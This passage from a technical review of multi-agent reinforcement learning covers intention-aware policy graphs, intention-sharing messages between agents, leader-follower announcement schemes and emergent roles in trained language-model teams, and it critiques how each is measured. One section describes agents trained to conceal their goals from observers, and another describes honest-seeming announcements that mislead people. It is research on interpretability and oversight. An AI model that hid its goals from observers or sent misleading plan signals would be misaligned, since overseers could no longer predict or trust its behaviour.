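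They also tried four descriptions of the game. One left out the partner, one included what the partner was holding, one included the partner's position, and one included both. To check each description, they built a surrogate agent that picks actions according to the graph's probabilities, and compared its reward with the original agent's. In a kitchen called Random 0, a counter separates the cooks, and the one on the left has to pass onions and dishes to the one on the right. For the cook that had learned to work with the imitator, the surrogates built without the partner's position lost 107.99 points, the pair's entire average score. The two built with the partner's position scored 0.61 and 8.61 points higher than the original. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but only this reading makes sense of a loss exactly equal to the score.) Earlier policy graphs of cooperating cooks had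 also needed the partner's position in this kitchen.

With a threshold of 0.5, the cook on the right from the first pair had an intention 77 percent of the time in Random 0, with 91 percent reliability. In Simple, reliability was also very high, but the cooks that mostly served soup had an intention only about 15 percent of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say this is because these cooks seem idle most of the time. The cutoff may be part of the reason, since a pair that scores 388 points delivers repeatedly, and another delivery will eventually follow from almost any situation.

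The random cook, a useful control, also had high reliability, because in a few situations random actions nearly always fulfill a desire. But in Simple it spent less than 0.1 percent of its time in these situations. High reliability is therefore evidence of purpose only if interpretability is also reasonably high.

### The film of the triangles

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that when people can't inspect an agent, they explain it by anthropomorphism, attributing to it the motives they would have themselves. This risks self-deception and harm. Their method is meant to turn these attributions into hypotheses that data can contradict.

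The classic evidence for the habit comes from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time and photographing each position. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The triangles bump into each other repeatedly, and later the large one breaks the walls of the rectangle.

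Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others saw living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In one account, a man plans to meet a girl, finds that she has brought another man, and fights him.

A second group of 36 was told to interpret the shapes as people, so their answers don't show that people do this spontaneously. But they largely agreed with each other. The large triangle was described with words like "aggressive" or "bully" by 97 percent, and 92 percent said that the disc entered the house to escape the fight. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two still saw human actions, although their stories varied much more.

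The viewers agreed because of the way the shapes moved, but no shape had a motive. Agreement among observers is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a motive. The test of matching human categories has the same limit, because people can immediately see a goal in something that has none.

The comparison with trained agents is imperfect because people made the film and chose movements that invite a story, while a trained agent responds to its surroundings. Heider and Simmel used words such as "chases" to describe the scenes because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. A story about motives can summarize movement well even if the thing that moves doesn't have those motives.

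### How well the metrics guard against projection

The metrics can rule out some explanations, such as the idea that both cooks contributed to a team's score. In a kitchen called Unident_s, the imitator and its partner scored 102 points, but the graph shows that the imitator did all the work. The partner never reached a situation in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. Another trained cook in that kitchen never served soup, even when it had the chance. Counting each cook's deliveries and onions would also have revealed these findings.

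The metrics are less of a safeguard when the same person chooses the predicates and the desires. Reliability averages only values that have already reached the threshold, so with $C = 0.5$ it can't be lower than 50 percent, and it is computed from the same graph that produced the intentions. In Random 0, the cook's intention metrics hardly differed between the four descriptions, although the surrogates built from two of them earned no reward. When a description omits the partner's position, the graph can join the start of one episode to the end of another and produce paths that the cook would never follow. A stricter check would take new recordings, find the moments at which the graph gives an intention of 0.9, and count how often the cook went on to fulfil the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the intentions over individual episodes, which is a step towards this, but they don't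 report such a count.

Interpretability is easy to raise, because a person can look at the stretches without an intention and propose new desires that fit them, as the method encourages. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that adding desires has no drawback, because it makes more behavior interpretable without affecting reliability. But anyone who adds desires after seeing the recordings can eventually explain nearly everything. One remedy would be to propose desires using half of the recordings and test them on the other half. Another would be to draw pairs of situations and actions at random from the graph and score them as if they were desires, for comparison. Using two people instead of one would help less, since Heider and Simmel's viewers agreed without being right.

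The method depends heavily on varied recordings, as a graph built from the film shows. If every situation occurs only once, every arrow has probability 1. Any event in the film would then have an intention value of 1 at every earlier moment, and the method would find, with perfect reliability, that the large triangle intended to break the house from the start. Overcooked recordings vary far more than the film, but the old StarCraft maps are closer to it because their battles unfold in nearly the same way each time.

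Even with good data, the value measures what will probably happen, not what the agent is trying to achieve. "The cook wants to deliver soup" and "the cook wants to empty its hands at the service tile" are defined by the same situations and action, so they get the same numbers. A blind Medivac that heals on a memorized schedule could also score highly for the desire to heal.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent that knows its environment perfectly intends a goal only if its policy makes reaching the goal as likely as any policy could. The cook in the worked example delivers with probability 0.48 from the Dish situation. If a better cook could always deliver, this cook wouldn't intend to deliver, whatever the threshold. A policy graph doesn't support this comparison because it contains only what the agent did. Under the stricter definition, many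 imperfect agents would also lack intentions, including most of those in Overcooked, and an event that no policy can avoid would meet the definition trivially.

The researchers sometimes attribute motives to the cooks that the graph can't confirm. They write that the cook with an intention of 0.505 to serve often abandons serving to let its partner do it, but the graph shows only that delivery frequently didn't follow when the partner was in that place. In another episode, a cook holding soup kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter, and they suggest that it had learned to keep the counter clear. The graph had no record of that situation, so it could neither support nor contradict this. An experiment could test the suggestion by putting other objects on the counter and seeing whether the cook tries to remove them too.

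### One cook or the whole kitchen

Each policy graph describes one agent. The partner appears only as part of the environment, in the predicates and the probabilities of what happens next. Studying the division of labor therefore requires comparing the two agents' graphs.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for Simple, where one cook in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served. The split was complete in the pair that learned together, while the imitator in the other pair also served occasionally. Both cooks can reach everything in this kitchen, so the layout alone doesn't force the split, which makes it more interesting than the one in Random 0. They don't report whether newly trained pairs would split the work the same way, but that would be easy to check because the predicates mean the same thing in every run.

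In Random 0, the method misses half of the team's work. The cooks on the left can't reach the pot or the service tile, so the method finds no intentions for them, and the 2025 paper leaves them out of its chart. But their partners couldn't make soup without the onions and dishes that these cooks passed over the counter. The 2024 paper suggests adding desires such as putting an onion on the counter, which would give these cooks an intention. This still wouldn't show that one cook passes the onion so that the other can cook it, because a desire refers to a single agent's action.

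The method could come closer to explaining the division of labor by comparing both cooks' intentions at the same moment. If one starts cooking whenever the other begins to serve, and changes when the other changes, their jobs depend on each other. If each keeps to its own habit whatever the other does, the division is only a pair of fixed preferences. Neither paper runs this analysis.

Later work has mostly extended the method to settings other than teams. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies it to driving, using desires that people wrote for a single vehicle. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* does explain teams, by summarizing the order in which agents complete tasks and where they cooperate. Such a summary could show that one cook has to put an onion on the counter before the other can use it, but it doesn't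 measure what either cook intends.

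## Intention Sharing: agents that tell teammates their plans

A policy graph attributes intentions to an agent from the outside, and neither cook learns from it what the other will do. Agents can also describe their own plans and send those descriptions to each other while they work. Most earlier methods trained agents to exchange what they had observed. In *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Sung (2021) call their version of sharing plans Intention Sharing. They compare the message to a car's turn signal, which shows other drivers the car's next move, not what its driver currently sees.

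Researchers can change or remove an intention signal because it is part of the system, which makes it easier to test than a goal that an observer attributes to an agent. The signal may still fail to describe what the sender later does, and teammates may ignore it.

### From an imagined trajectory to a message

In Intention Sharing, every agent trains two models alongside its policy. One predicts the teammates' actions from the agent's own observation. The other predicts how that observation will change, given everyone's actions:

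$$\hat a^{-i}_t = f_a(o^i_t), \qquad \hat o^i_{t+1} = o^i_t + f_o(o^i_t, a^i_t, \hat a^{-i}_t)$$

Here $o^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the observation and action of agent $i$, and $\hat a^{-i}_t$ are the predicted actions of the others. The agent feeds the predicted observation into its policy to get the action it would take there, then repeats the procedure. A car near a junction might predict that the car on its left will slow down and that its own distance to the junction will shrink from ten metres to eight. Its policy might then return the action of driving on. After $H$ steps the agent has an imagined trajectory. The first entry is its current observation and action, and the rest are predictions.

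An attention mechanism compresses this trajectory into one vector, the message:

$$m^i_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h v_h$$

$v_h$ is a learned summary of step $h$. Steps that better match the messages from the previous time step get larger weights $\alpha_h$, computed with the same formula as in ACORM's attention. Suppose a car imagines three steps, the summaries are its planned speeds, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the matches are 0, 1 and 2. The weights are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the message is 0.40. A car that planned to drive at 0.4 throughout would send the same message, even though only the first car plans to brake. Real messages contain more numbers, so they lose less information, but nobody can read a plan directly from them.

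Training does not require the message to be an accurate plan either. It adjusts the attention weights to raise the agents' expected rewards. If the weights favor the first entry of the trajectory, the message mostly describes the present, much like the observation-sharing messages that Kim and colleagues wanted to go beyond.

### What the first teams gained

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with ten seeds each. In the first, two to four predators chase nine prey. In the versions with two or three predators, the predators all start from the same spot and have to spread out. In the second task, three large agents must each reach their own landmark without colliding. The third is a road junction, where each car can see the positions of all cars but not the routes the others will take.

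Intention Sharing did significantly better than the other communication methods. In one of these, Comm-OA, agents send only their own observation and action. It did about as well as MADDPG, the underlying algorithm without any messages. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the one-step delay before a message arrives. In the predator and landmark tasks, the agents could also already see most of what a teammate's observation contains. The junction result is harder to explain, because a car's observation there includes its route, which the other cars can't see, yet sending it brought no clear gain.

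The comparison with MADDPG does not show whether agents benefited from their teammates' plans. Each agent's policy receives all the messages from the previous step, including its own, so an agent could benefit from its own forecast even if it ignored everyone else's. Blocking only the teammates' messages after training would separate the two explanations. The predators that spread out could also have learned this division of labor without messages. Each has its own network, so predator 1 could learn always to go left and predator 2 always to go right.

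Other researchers developed a similar method, MACI, at about the same time. The survey *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes how MACI agents exchange encoded imagined futures with their neighbors for several rounds before acting. Unlike agents with Intention Sharing, MACI agents do not model their teammates' actions.

### Plans as symbols

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, put two agents on a grid with two goals. The team succeeds when the agents stand on different goals, and each agent sees only objects within two cells. With their method, Intention Communication, an agent imagines three steps ahead, and a network condenses the imagined states into eight symbols from an alphabet of eight. The alternative was a single bit whose meaning the agents had to work out during training. These are the success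 rates, in percent:

| Messages | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One learned bit | 30.8 | 12.2 |
| Compressed plan | 99.9 | 96.5 |

The gap is huge, but no team in the experiment was trained to send its observations, so the result does not show that sending plans is better than sending observations. The plan message may even contain the observations. Eight symbols with eight options each allow about 16.8 million messages, while the larger grid has 225³, or about 11.4 million, ways to place the sender and the two goals. One message can therefore hold the exact locations of all three, which is everything an agent needs to tell its partner, and the network that generates the message starts from the agent's observation. An agent that cannot see a goal would probably find the goal's location more useful than three steps of its partner's plan.

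The other two rows are weak baselines. On the smaller grid, two agents moving at random would end up on different goals in roughly 3 percent of episodes, so the team without messages learned something worse than random movement. The one-bit team has 1/24 of the capacity per message. Hill and colleagues also tried longer learned messages, but almost all of those teams succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. This supports their view that an imposed structure makes a message easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the structure has to be a plan.

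### Plans as probabilities

The messages in *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) are easier to interpret. Simulated cars can accelerate, slow down, keep their speed, or change lanes to the left or right. They communicate in two rounds at every step. In the first round, each car sends an encoded version of its observation and the probabilities it gave to the five actions one step earlier. In the second, it sends an intention signal, the probabilities it expects to give those actions over the next two steps. The signal has ten numbers, one for each action at each of the two steps.

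The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which all the communicating cars arrived safely. MAGIC is the best of three earlier methods in which cars share encoded observations.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Parada and colleagues used three seeds, and the standard deviations for lane merging are about 10 points, so IntNet's lead there is much larger than the noise. At an intersection with ten cars, IntNet had collisions in 5.2 percent of episodes, against 15.4 percent for another method that shares observations. Unlike Hill and colleagues, Parada and colleagues compare sharing plans with sharing observations, although IntNet cars share both.

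But IntNet differs from MAGIC in more than the intention signal, for example in the action probabilities that cars send in the first round. Parada and colleagues trained versions that predict one to six steps ahead and found that predicting more than two made the results worse, much as longer predictions did for R3DM. They did not train a version that predicts zero steps, which would have isolated the effect of the intention signal.

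### How an honest announcement becomes false

Two agents must go through different doors, and both announce "left". Each hears the other's announcement and reasonably switches to the right, so they collide. Both announcements were honest, because each agent would have gone left if it had not heard the other.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, call this mismatch between an announced intention and the final decision "message deceiving", although no agent sets out to deceive. In their example, two cars at a crossroads both announce that they will wait, and then both drive. They write the two stages as

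$$\tilde u_1 = \pi(o_1), \quad \tilde u_2 = \pi(o_2) \qquad \text{and then} \qquad u_1 = \pi(o_1, \tilde u_2), \quad u_2 = \pi(o_2, \tilde u_1)$$

where $\tilde u$ is the announced action and $u$ the final one. Each agent responds to what the other would have done, not to what it does. IntNet has the same structure, because its cars decide only after they have received each other's forecasts.

Randomness helps only a little. If both agents announce "left" and each independently switches with probability $p$, they end up at different doors when exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, at most one half. Identical agents that react to each other simultaneously and have no other way to tell themselves apart cannot do better in a single round.

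### Leaders and followers

The remedy that Liu and colleagues chose is one-sided sharing. Agent 1 decides without hearing agent 2's intention, announces its decision and sticks to it. Agent 2 then decides:

$$u_1 = \pi(o_1), \qquad u_2 = \pi(o_2, u_1)$$

If agent 1 says "left", it goes left, and agent 2 can safely go right.

A larger team needs an order of leaders and followers, and Liu and colleagues let the agents learn one that depends on the situation. An attention mechanism estimates how much each agent depends on each of the others, and every agent's dependencies add up to 1. In a team of three, for example, agent A might depend on B by 0.6 and on C by 0.4, B on A by 0.9 and on C by 0.1, and C on A by 0.7 and on B by 0.3. An agent's score is the total by which others depend on it, minus 1. A scores 0.6, B −0.1 and C −0.5, so A becomes the first leader. The program then adds the agent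 with the strongest link to anyone already placed, which is B, and then C, whose strongest link is also to A. If an agent depends most on someone who has no place yet, the program instead starts a new tree with the highest-scoring agent that remains. The resulting set of trees is called a forest. Agents pass their decisions only down the trees, from leaders to followers, but all agents still share their observations.

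In one test, eight predators hunt eight prey, and two adjacent predators have to strike at the same moment. The team receives a penalty if a predator strikes alone. Intention Sharing failed to solve the task, while the forest learned it quickly at every penalty level. The forest also beat Intention Sharing and four other communication methods on four StarCraft maps, including corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Win rates on these maps aren't evidence that a team needs announcements, since tuned QMIX wins on corridor without any.

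The comparison of sharing patterns is more informative. Liu and colleagues replaced the learned forest with a fixed line, in which agents decide one after another, and with a random forest. Both did better than a team without messages, while versions with mutual sharing did poorly. They conclude that false announcements are widespread under mutual sharing, which is plausible but inferred from win rates. Counting how often an agent's final action differs from the one it announced would measure this directly.

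One-sided sharing also has drawbacks. Followers have to wait for their leaders, so a line of ten agents needs ten turns, and Liu and colleagues limit the depth of the trees to save time. A shallow forest prevents false announcements, but agents can still collide because two followers of the same leader don't hear each other. With three agents and three doors, for example, the leader may take the left door and both followers the middle one.

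The forest also creates its own division of labor. Different agents can take the role of leader as the situation changes, and the role affects behavior because followers use the leader's decision as an input to their own. The role determines only that the leader decides first, not what it does on the battlefield.

### Announcements as drafts

Instead of choosing a leader, agents can keep revising their decisions until they agree. In *Intention Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, 2020), agents pass initial decisions to their neighbors and revise them after hearing back. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) studies a version for large fleets of agents that must reach their destinations without colliding. Its smallest example is a narrow corridor where two agents have to swap ends. Either agent can go first, but the other must wait.

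Three existing methods found a valid pair of actions only about half the time in this corridor, although their agents communicate, because each agent still draws its action at random, independently of the other, after the last message. If both go with probability one half, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time. With Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), each agent starts from a random intent, revises it over several rounds of messages, and uses only the last version. The pair of actions was valid 94.8 percent of the time after 4 rounds, 99.6 percent after 8, and 99.9 percent after 12.

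A simple rule shows why rounds help so much. Let both agents flip a coin, keep their choices if they differ, and flip again if they clash. The chance of a clash halves each time, so after $k$ rounds the agents succeed with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k+1}.$$

That is 96.9 percent for four rounds and 99.8 percent for eight. DMM, which learned to revise by imitating an expert planner's solutions, comes close to this. Many of its early announcements turn out to be false, but they do no harm because the agents treat them as drafts. The approach also works on much larger problems. Vyaltsev and colleagues report that a version with further training solved 1,598 of 1,600 benchmark tasks, with help from a procedure that corrects conflicting moves.

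### Positive signalling and positive listening

A team whose agents send messages may win for reasons other than communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for communication to work. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's action probabilities from what they would be with an empty message.

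Positive signalling and positive listening can each occur without the other. An agent that always sends the name of the door it is about to take shows positive signalling, even if its partner ignores every message. A partner that swerves whenever it receives a message shows positive listening, even if the messages are random.

Hill and colleagues looked for both in their one-bit method, on a small grid where the agents can see everything. One agent moved up 13.5 percent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5 percent after receiving a 1, which they treat as a sign that the messages influence the receiver. But both agents see the same grid, so the sender's bit and the receiver's move may both follow from the positions on it. Their other test avoids this problem by replacing every message in the trained team with 0. The success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent, and on a grid with limited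 vision from 31.9 to 30.3 percent. With 1,000 test episodes per condition, the standard error of the first difference would be about 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The agents hardly used the bit, if they used it at all. Hill and colleagues ran this test on the one-bit messages and not on the compressed plans their argument depends on.

Kim, Liu, Parada and their colleagues mainly compare teams trained separately with and without a particular kind of message. These comparisons show whether a method helps a team learn, but not whether a trained agent would act differently if it received a different message. The same difficulty came up with RODE's action groups.

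Both conditions are also too weak for an intention signal. A message that contains only the sender's position satisfies positive signalling without describing any plan. A real announcement should predict the sender's next actions better than its position and observation do. The receiver should also respond to the content, so if someone replaces "left" with "right" in the message, the partner should take the other door. Blanking the message can only show that the partner's behaviour changes. The leader-follower forest meets the first requirement by design, since a leader carries out exactly what it announces, but whether the followers respond correctly depends on training.

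### One term that reveals or hides a goal

Agents can also reveal their plans through their movements, without a message channel. In Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, an agent called Alice knows which of two goals is worth a reward. A second agent, Bob, doesn't know and has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, with the objective

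$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S)$$

where $r$ is her reward and $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between her action and the goal, given where she is. A positive $\beta$ rewards her for moving in ways that give the goal away, and a negative one for concealing it. The same term does both, and only its sign changes.

Suppose the two goals are equally likely. From one cell, Alice goes left with probability 0.8 if the goal is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right, and she goes right the rest of the time. Averaged over both goals, she goes left half the time, so the information her move gives about the goal is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. If she always went up from that cell, the information would be zero. R3DM's intrinsic reward uses the same kind of comparison, with roles in place of goals.

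In the first experiment, the goals are the top corners of a 5 × 5 grid. With a positive $\beta$, Alice moves towards the correct side from her first step, while with a negative $\beta$ she goes straight up for as long as she can before turning. Both routes are equally short, so hiding the goal doesn't slow her down. Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice and trained Bob to follow her. Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. For each of five Alices per setting, they trained ten Bobs and kept the best, so the difference probably isn't due to a few poorly trained Bobs.

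In the second experiment, Alice has to take a detour to hide her goal. Each door has its own key, and the detour leads to a master key that opens both. When training rewarded her for hiding the goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, depending on the random initialization. When she was trained without that reward, Bob, whose path is shorter, reached the door first or at the same time in nearly every episode. Against the Alices that hid the goal, he did so much less than half the time.

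These results show a limit on how well an outside observer can recognize an agent's goal. If Alice's actions carry no information about her goal, no observer can use them to guess it better than chance. The results are also clear evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers changed one number in Alice's training and Bob's performance changed in the predicted direction.

### Messages for teammates and messages for people

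A message that helps a teammate may mean nothing to a person. The vectors in Intention Sharing and the eight symbols of Hill and colleagues get their meaning during training, and a retrained team may use the same symbol for something else. IntNet's probabilities and the forest's announced actions have the same format in every run, so anyone who knows the list of actions can read them, but a readable message may still be false. A trained receiver can learn how much to trust an announcement because training exposes it to the consequences. A person who reads "wait" will probably believe it, so the mutual revision that makes two cars collide could also mislead a passenger watching their displays.

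Strouse and colleagues suggest that people may find agents that share their intentions easier to understand. Their experiments don't test this, because Bob is a neural network that has hundreds of thousands of training steps to learn Alice's habits. A person who sees her once might not notice that a step to the left means anything.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, aim at human readers directly. They represent an agent's intention as a picture of the future, a predicted state of the whole game that the agent is heading for. To choose which states matter, they calculate a polarization index, the average amount by which an action falls short of the best one:

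$$PI(s) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u} \Big( \max_{u'} Q(s, u') - Q(s, u) \Big)$$

$Q(s,u)$ is the value of action $u$ in state $s$, and $|U|$ is the number of actions. If four actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, the index is 1, and a random choice would do little damage. If they are worth 10, 0, 0 and 0, the index is 7.5, and the state is decisive. For each moment in a recording, the method picks a later state with a high index, giving less weight to distant ones. A diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images, learns to produce that state from the agent's current situation.

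This is easier to read than a vector, but a decisive state may not be one the agent is trying to reach. An ambush in which only one move saves the team would also have a high index. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't use "intention" as a technical term and mean any information that helps people understand the agent's future decisions. The tests they list in their introduction use a grid world and SMAC battles, not human readers, so they don't measure whether the pictures help people in this way.

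The search-and-rescue study, in which participants answered prediction questions with and without an explanation, offers a better model. Researchers could show one group the battle with the predicted state or announced plan, show another group only the battle, and ask both what the agent will do next. A third group could receive announcements from a different battle. If the third group were as confident as the first, the announcements would be making people confident whether or not they were informative.

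## Roles that form in trained language-model teams

Many teams of language models get their roles from instructions in the prompt, as in *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026). Two studies from August 2026 examine roles that come from training instead. In the first, seven game-playing agents divided a job among themselves without role labels. The second, *ExRole*, extracts roles from recordings of a team and gives them back to the team as instructions.

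### A private adapter for each agent

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on games including Cleanup, in which seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. Before training, the model played badly. In one episode, an agent with dirt to its north faced west and fired its cleaning beam into the sand. The model fired the beam in 95.8 percent of its decisions and never turned.

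Two changes made training work. First, an agent picks a letter from a menu of options such as "eat the apple at (2, 11)" or "clean the dirt at (4, 5)" instead of choosing single moves, and an ordinary program works out the steps. The menu leaves out options that would fail at that moment. Second, each agent has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the model all the agents share stays fixed.

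The reward belongs to the whole team. In each round, the training program plays several episodes and gives every agent the same credit for episode $k$:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_k$ is the team's reward in that episode, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the round. Suppose the team gets 100, 80, 80 and 60 apples in a round of four episodes. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation about 14.1, so the credits are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every agent then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the first episode. An agent can therefore be rewarded for cleaning, although a cleaner eats nothing, but an agent that stood still during that episode gets the same credit.

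### Eaters, cleaners and one agent that hardly moves

After training, the Cleanup team was clearly split between eating and cleaning. Three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three stayed by the river and ate none, and the seventh barely moved. The team collected about 93 apples per episode on average, but three agents eating 57 each would already make 171. The individual counts must have a different basis from the team average, but Mao and Perrault don't explain the difference.

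The seven agents have the same abilities, so unit type can't explain who cleans.

Mao and Perrault tried two variations, which show that the split depended on both private adapters and the action menu. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples. Its reward sometimes jumped to about 55 during training, then fell back because everyone cleaned or everyone ate. When the agents kept their private adapters but wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, the team collected about 60 apples, but all seven agents ate, and the biggest eater changed from episode to episode.

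The menu also makes the roles easy to name, because an "eater" is an agent that keeps choosing the option "eat". A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the options from the game's code, so part of the match between the roles and human categories existed before training, as with RODE's action groups.

Mao and Perrault conclude that a single shared adapter can't hold specialized roles, which is too general a conclusion from an experiment with one model and one training seed. In *Avalon-M1*, training changed which roles a single shared model gives to its copies. On software tasks, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while lead roles rose by 11.5 and verification roles by 13.5. These figures count only role titles. The version of ExRole with one shared adapter is stronger counterevidence because its agents did behave differently.

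Swapping two agents' adapters after training would show where the Cleanup roles come from. If an agent with an eater's adapter still eats when it starts in a cleaner's place, the role is in the adapter. If it cleans instead, the starting place or the state of the river determines the job. Mao and Perrault do not report a swap. *NeuroMAS* (2026), another system with one adapter per agent and no role prompts, compares each agent's outputs with those of the unadapted model on the same input. This measures how much training has changed each agent, but not whether the agents differ from each other, since training can change two agents in the same way.

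### The cook who waits

The same training method gave a very different result in Overcooked. Mao and Perrault used a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode, and Mao and Perrault describe it as one worker and one idler. Agent 0 loaded onions in about 69 percent of its choices and also did the later stages, while agent 1 waited in about 72 percent of its choices. The cooks never passed anything to each other over a counter. Alone in the kitchen, agent 0 delivered 4 soups and agent 1 delivered 2.

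The 69 percent is weaker evidence of a role than it looks. Making a soup alone takes ten choices. Six are picking up and placing the three onions, and the other four are starting the pot, fetching a dish, filling it and delivering it. If "loading" includes fetching the onions, a cook with no specialty would spend 60 percent of its choices on loading.

Agent 1 may also be less idle than it seems. The pair delivered 6.8 soups, while agent 0 alone delivered only 4. Both cooks can reach the same two pots, so agent 1 could serve a soup that agent 0 had started, and neither would need to touch a counter. This is only a suspicion, because the solo figures may come from very few episodes. Counting who filled and who emptied each pot would settle it.

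In a second layout, Forced Coordination, neither half of the kitchen has everything needed to make and deliver soup, so the cooks must pass items to each other. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups, which is good evidence of cooperation. No agent could deliver alone in that kitchen, so Mao and Perrault's finding that each agent delivered none when alone is not further evidence.

### A score that counts waiting as a specialty

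Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026), in *Teams Without Teams*, propose a way to measure specialization from records of activity. For each person or agent, they find the kind of action that makes up the largest share of its activity, and then average these shares over the team:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u} \max_r \frac{x_{u,r}}{\sum_q x_{u,q}}$$

Here $x_{u,r}$ is the number of actions of kind $r$ by actor $u$, and $n$ is the number of actors. If waiting counts as a kind of action, the Overcooked pair scores (0.69 + 0.72) / 2, or about 0.71, and the cook that mostly waits raises the score more than the cook that works.

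Baillie-Dawe and colleagues designed the score for Wikipedia edits, where the problem hardly arises because someone who does nothing leaves no edits and isn't scored. But an agent in a game has to choose something at every decision, even if only to wait, and the records include its waiting. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues also warn that people with very few actions may automatically score high, since anyone who makes a single edit scores 1.

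Excluding waiting doesn't fix the score, because the score still doesn't compare agents with each other. The untrained Cleanup agents fired their cleaning beams in 95.8 percent of decisions, so that team would score at least 0.958, even though all seven agents were doing the same thing and collected no apples.

### What a better measure needs

A measure of the division of labor should depend on how the agents' work differs. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents have the same mix of actions and 1 when their mixes don't overlap. The comparison covers seven kinds of kitchen work and leaves out waiting.

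A measure should also show how much of the work each agent does. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) pairs its specialization score with one for utilization, because specialization can look nearly perfect when one agent handles almost everything and the others have tiny niches. Utilization is the entropy of the shares of work, scaled so that 1 means equal shares and 0 means that one agent does it all. Here is how the three measures would rate four imaginary pairs of cooks, with waiting counted only in the first:

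| What the cooks do | Specialization score | Divergence | Balance of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loads onions, the other serves equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both do half of each job | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both only load onions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One does half of each job, the other only waits | 0.75 | Undefined | 0 |

Only the first pair has both high divergence and high balance. Divergence alone can easily mislead, because it can be high even when one agent does almost all the work. Suppose one cook makes 100 useful actions, 10 of them deliveries, and the other makes a single delivery and then waits. The divergence is 0.76, well above the parallelizability study's threshold of 0.5 for a specialist team, but the balance is only 0.08.

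Neither measure shows whether the agents need each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts the occasions when one agent's action makes another's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other uses it for a soup. The count excludes objects that are only passed back and forth. In a kitchen where one cook can do everything, pairs trained by two different methods each earned 120 points, but one averaged 10.23 such occasions and the other 1.82. With human partners, the correlation between reward and this count was 0.81 where the layout forced cooperation and 0.19 where it didn't.

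Even an agent that does nothing may be helping. In Commons Harvest, Mao and Perrault's third game, apples stop growing back on a patch once someone eats the last one. The untrained team stripped all six patches by about step 200. In the trained team, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and about 2.5 patches survived to the end, at step 400. A measure that ignores waiting would miss part of how the trained team succeeded.

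Biologists have the same difficulty with insects that do nothing, and they address it by removing workers. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* reports that when researchers removed the most active workers, idle ones took over in one ant species but not in bumble bees. In *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, researchers removed the idle ants instead, and the others did not replace them. In the Cleanup team, removing a cleaner would show whether the seventh agent is a reserve, and removing the seventh agent would show whether the team loses anything without it.

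### How ExRole finds its roles

ExRole's teams answer questions that require several facts, such as where a film's director was born. Three agents take turns, for at most six turns in total. On each turn, an agent can leave a short message and must either search a collection of documents or give the final answer. All three are the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

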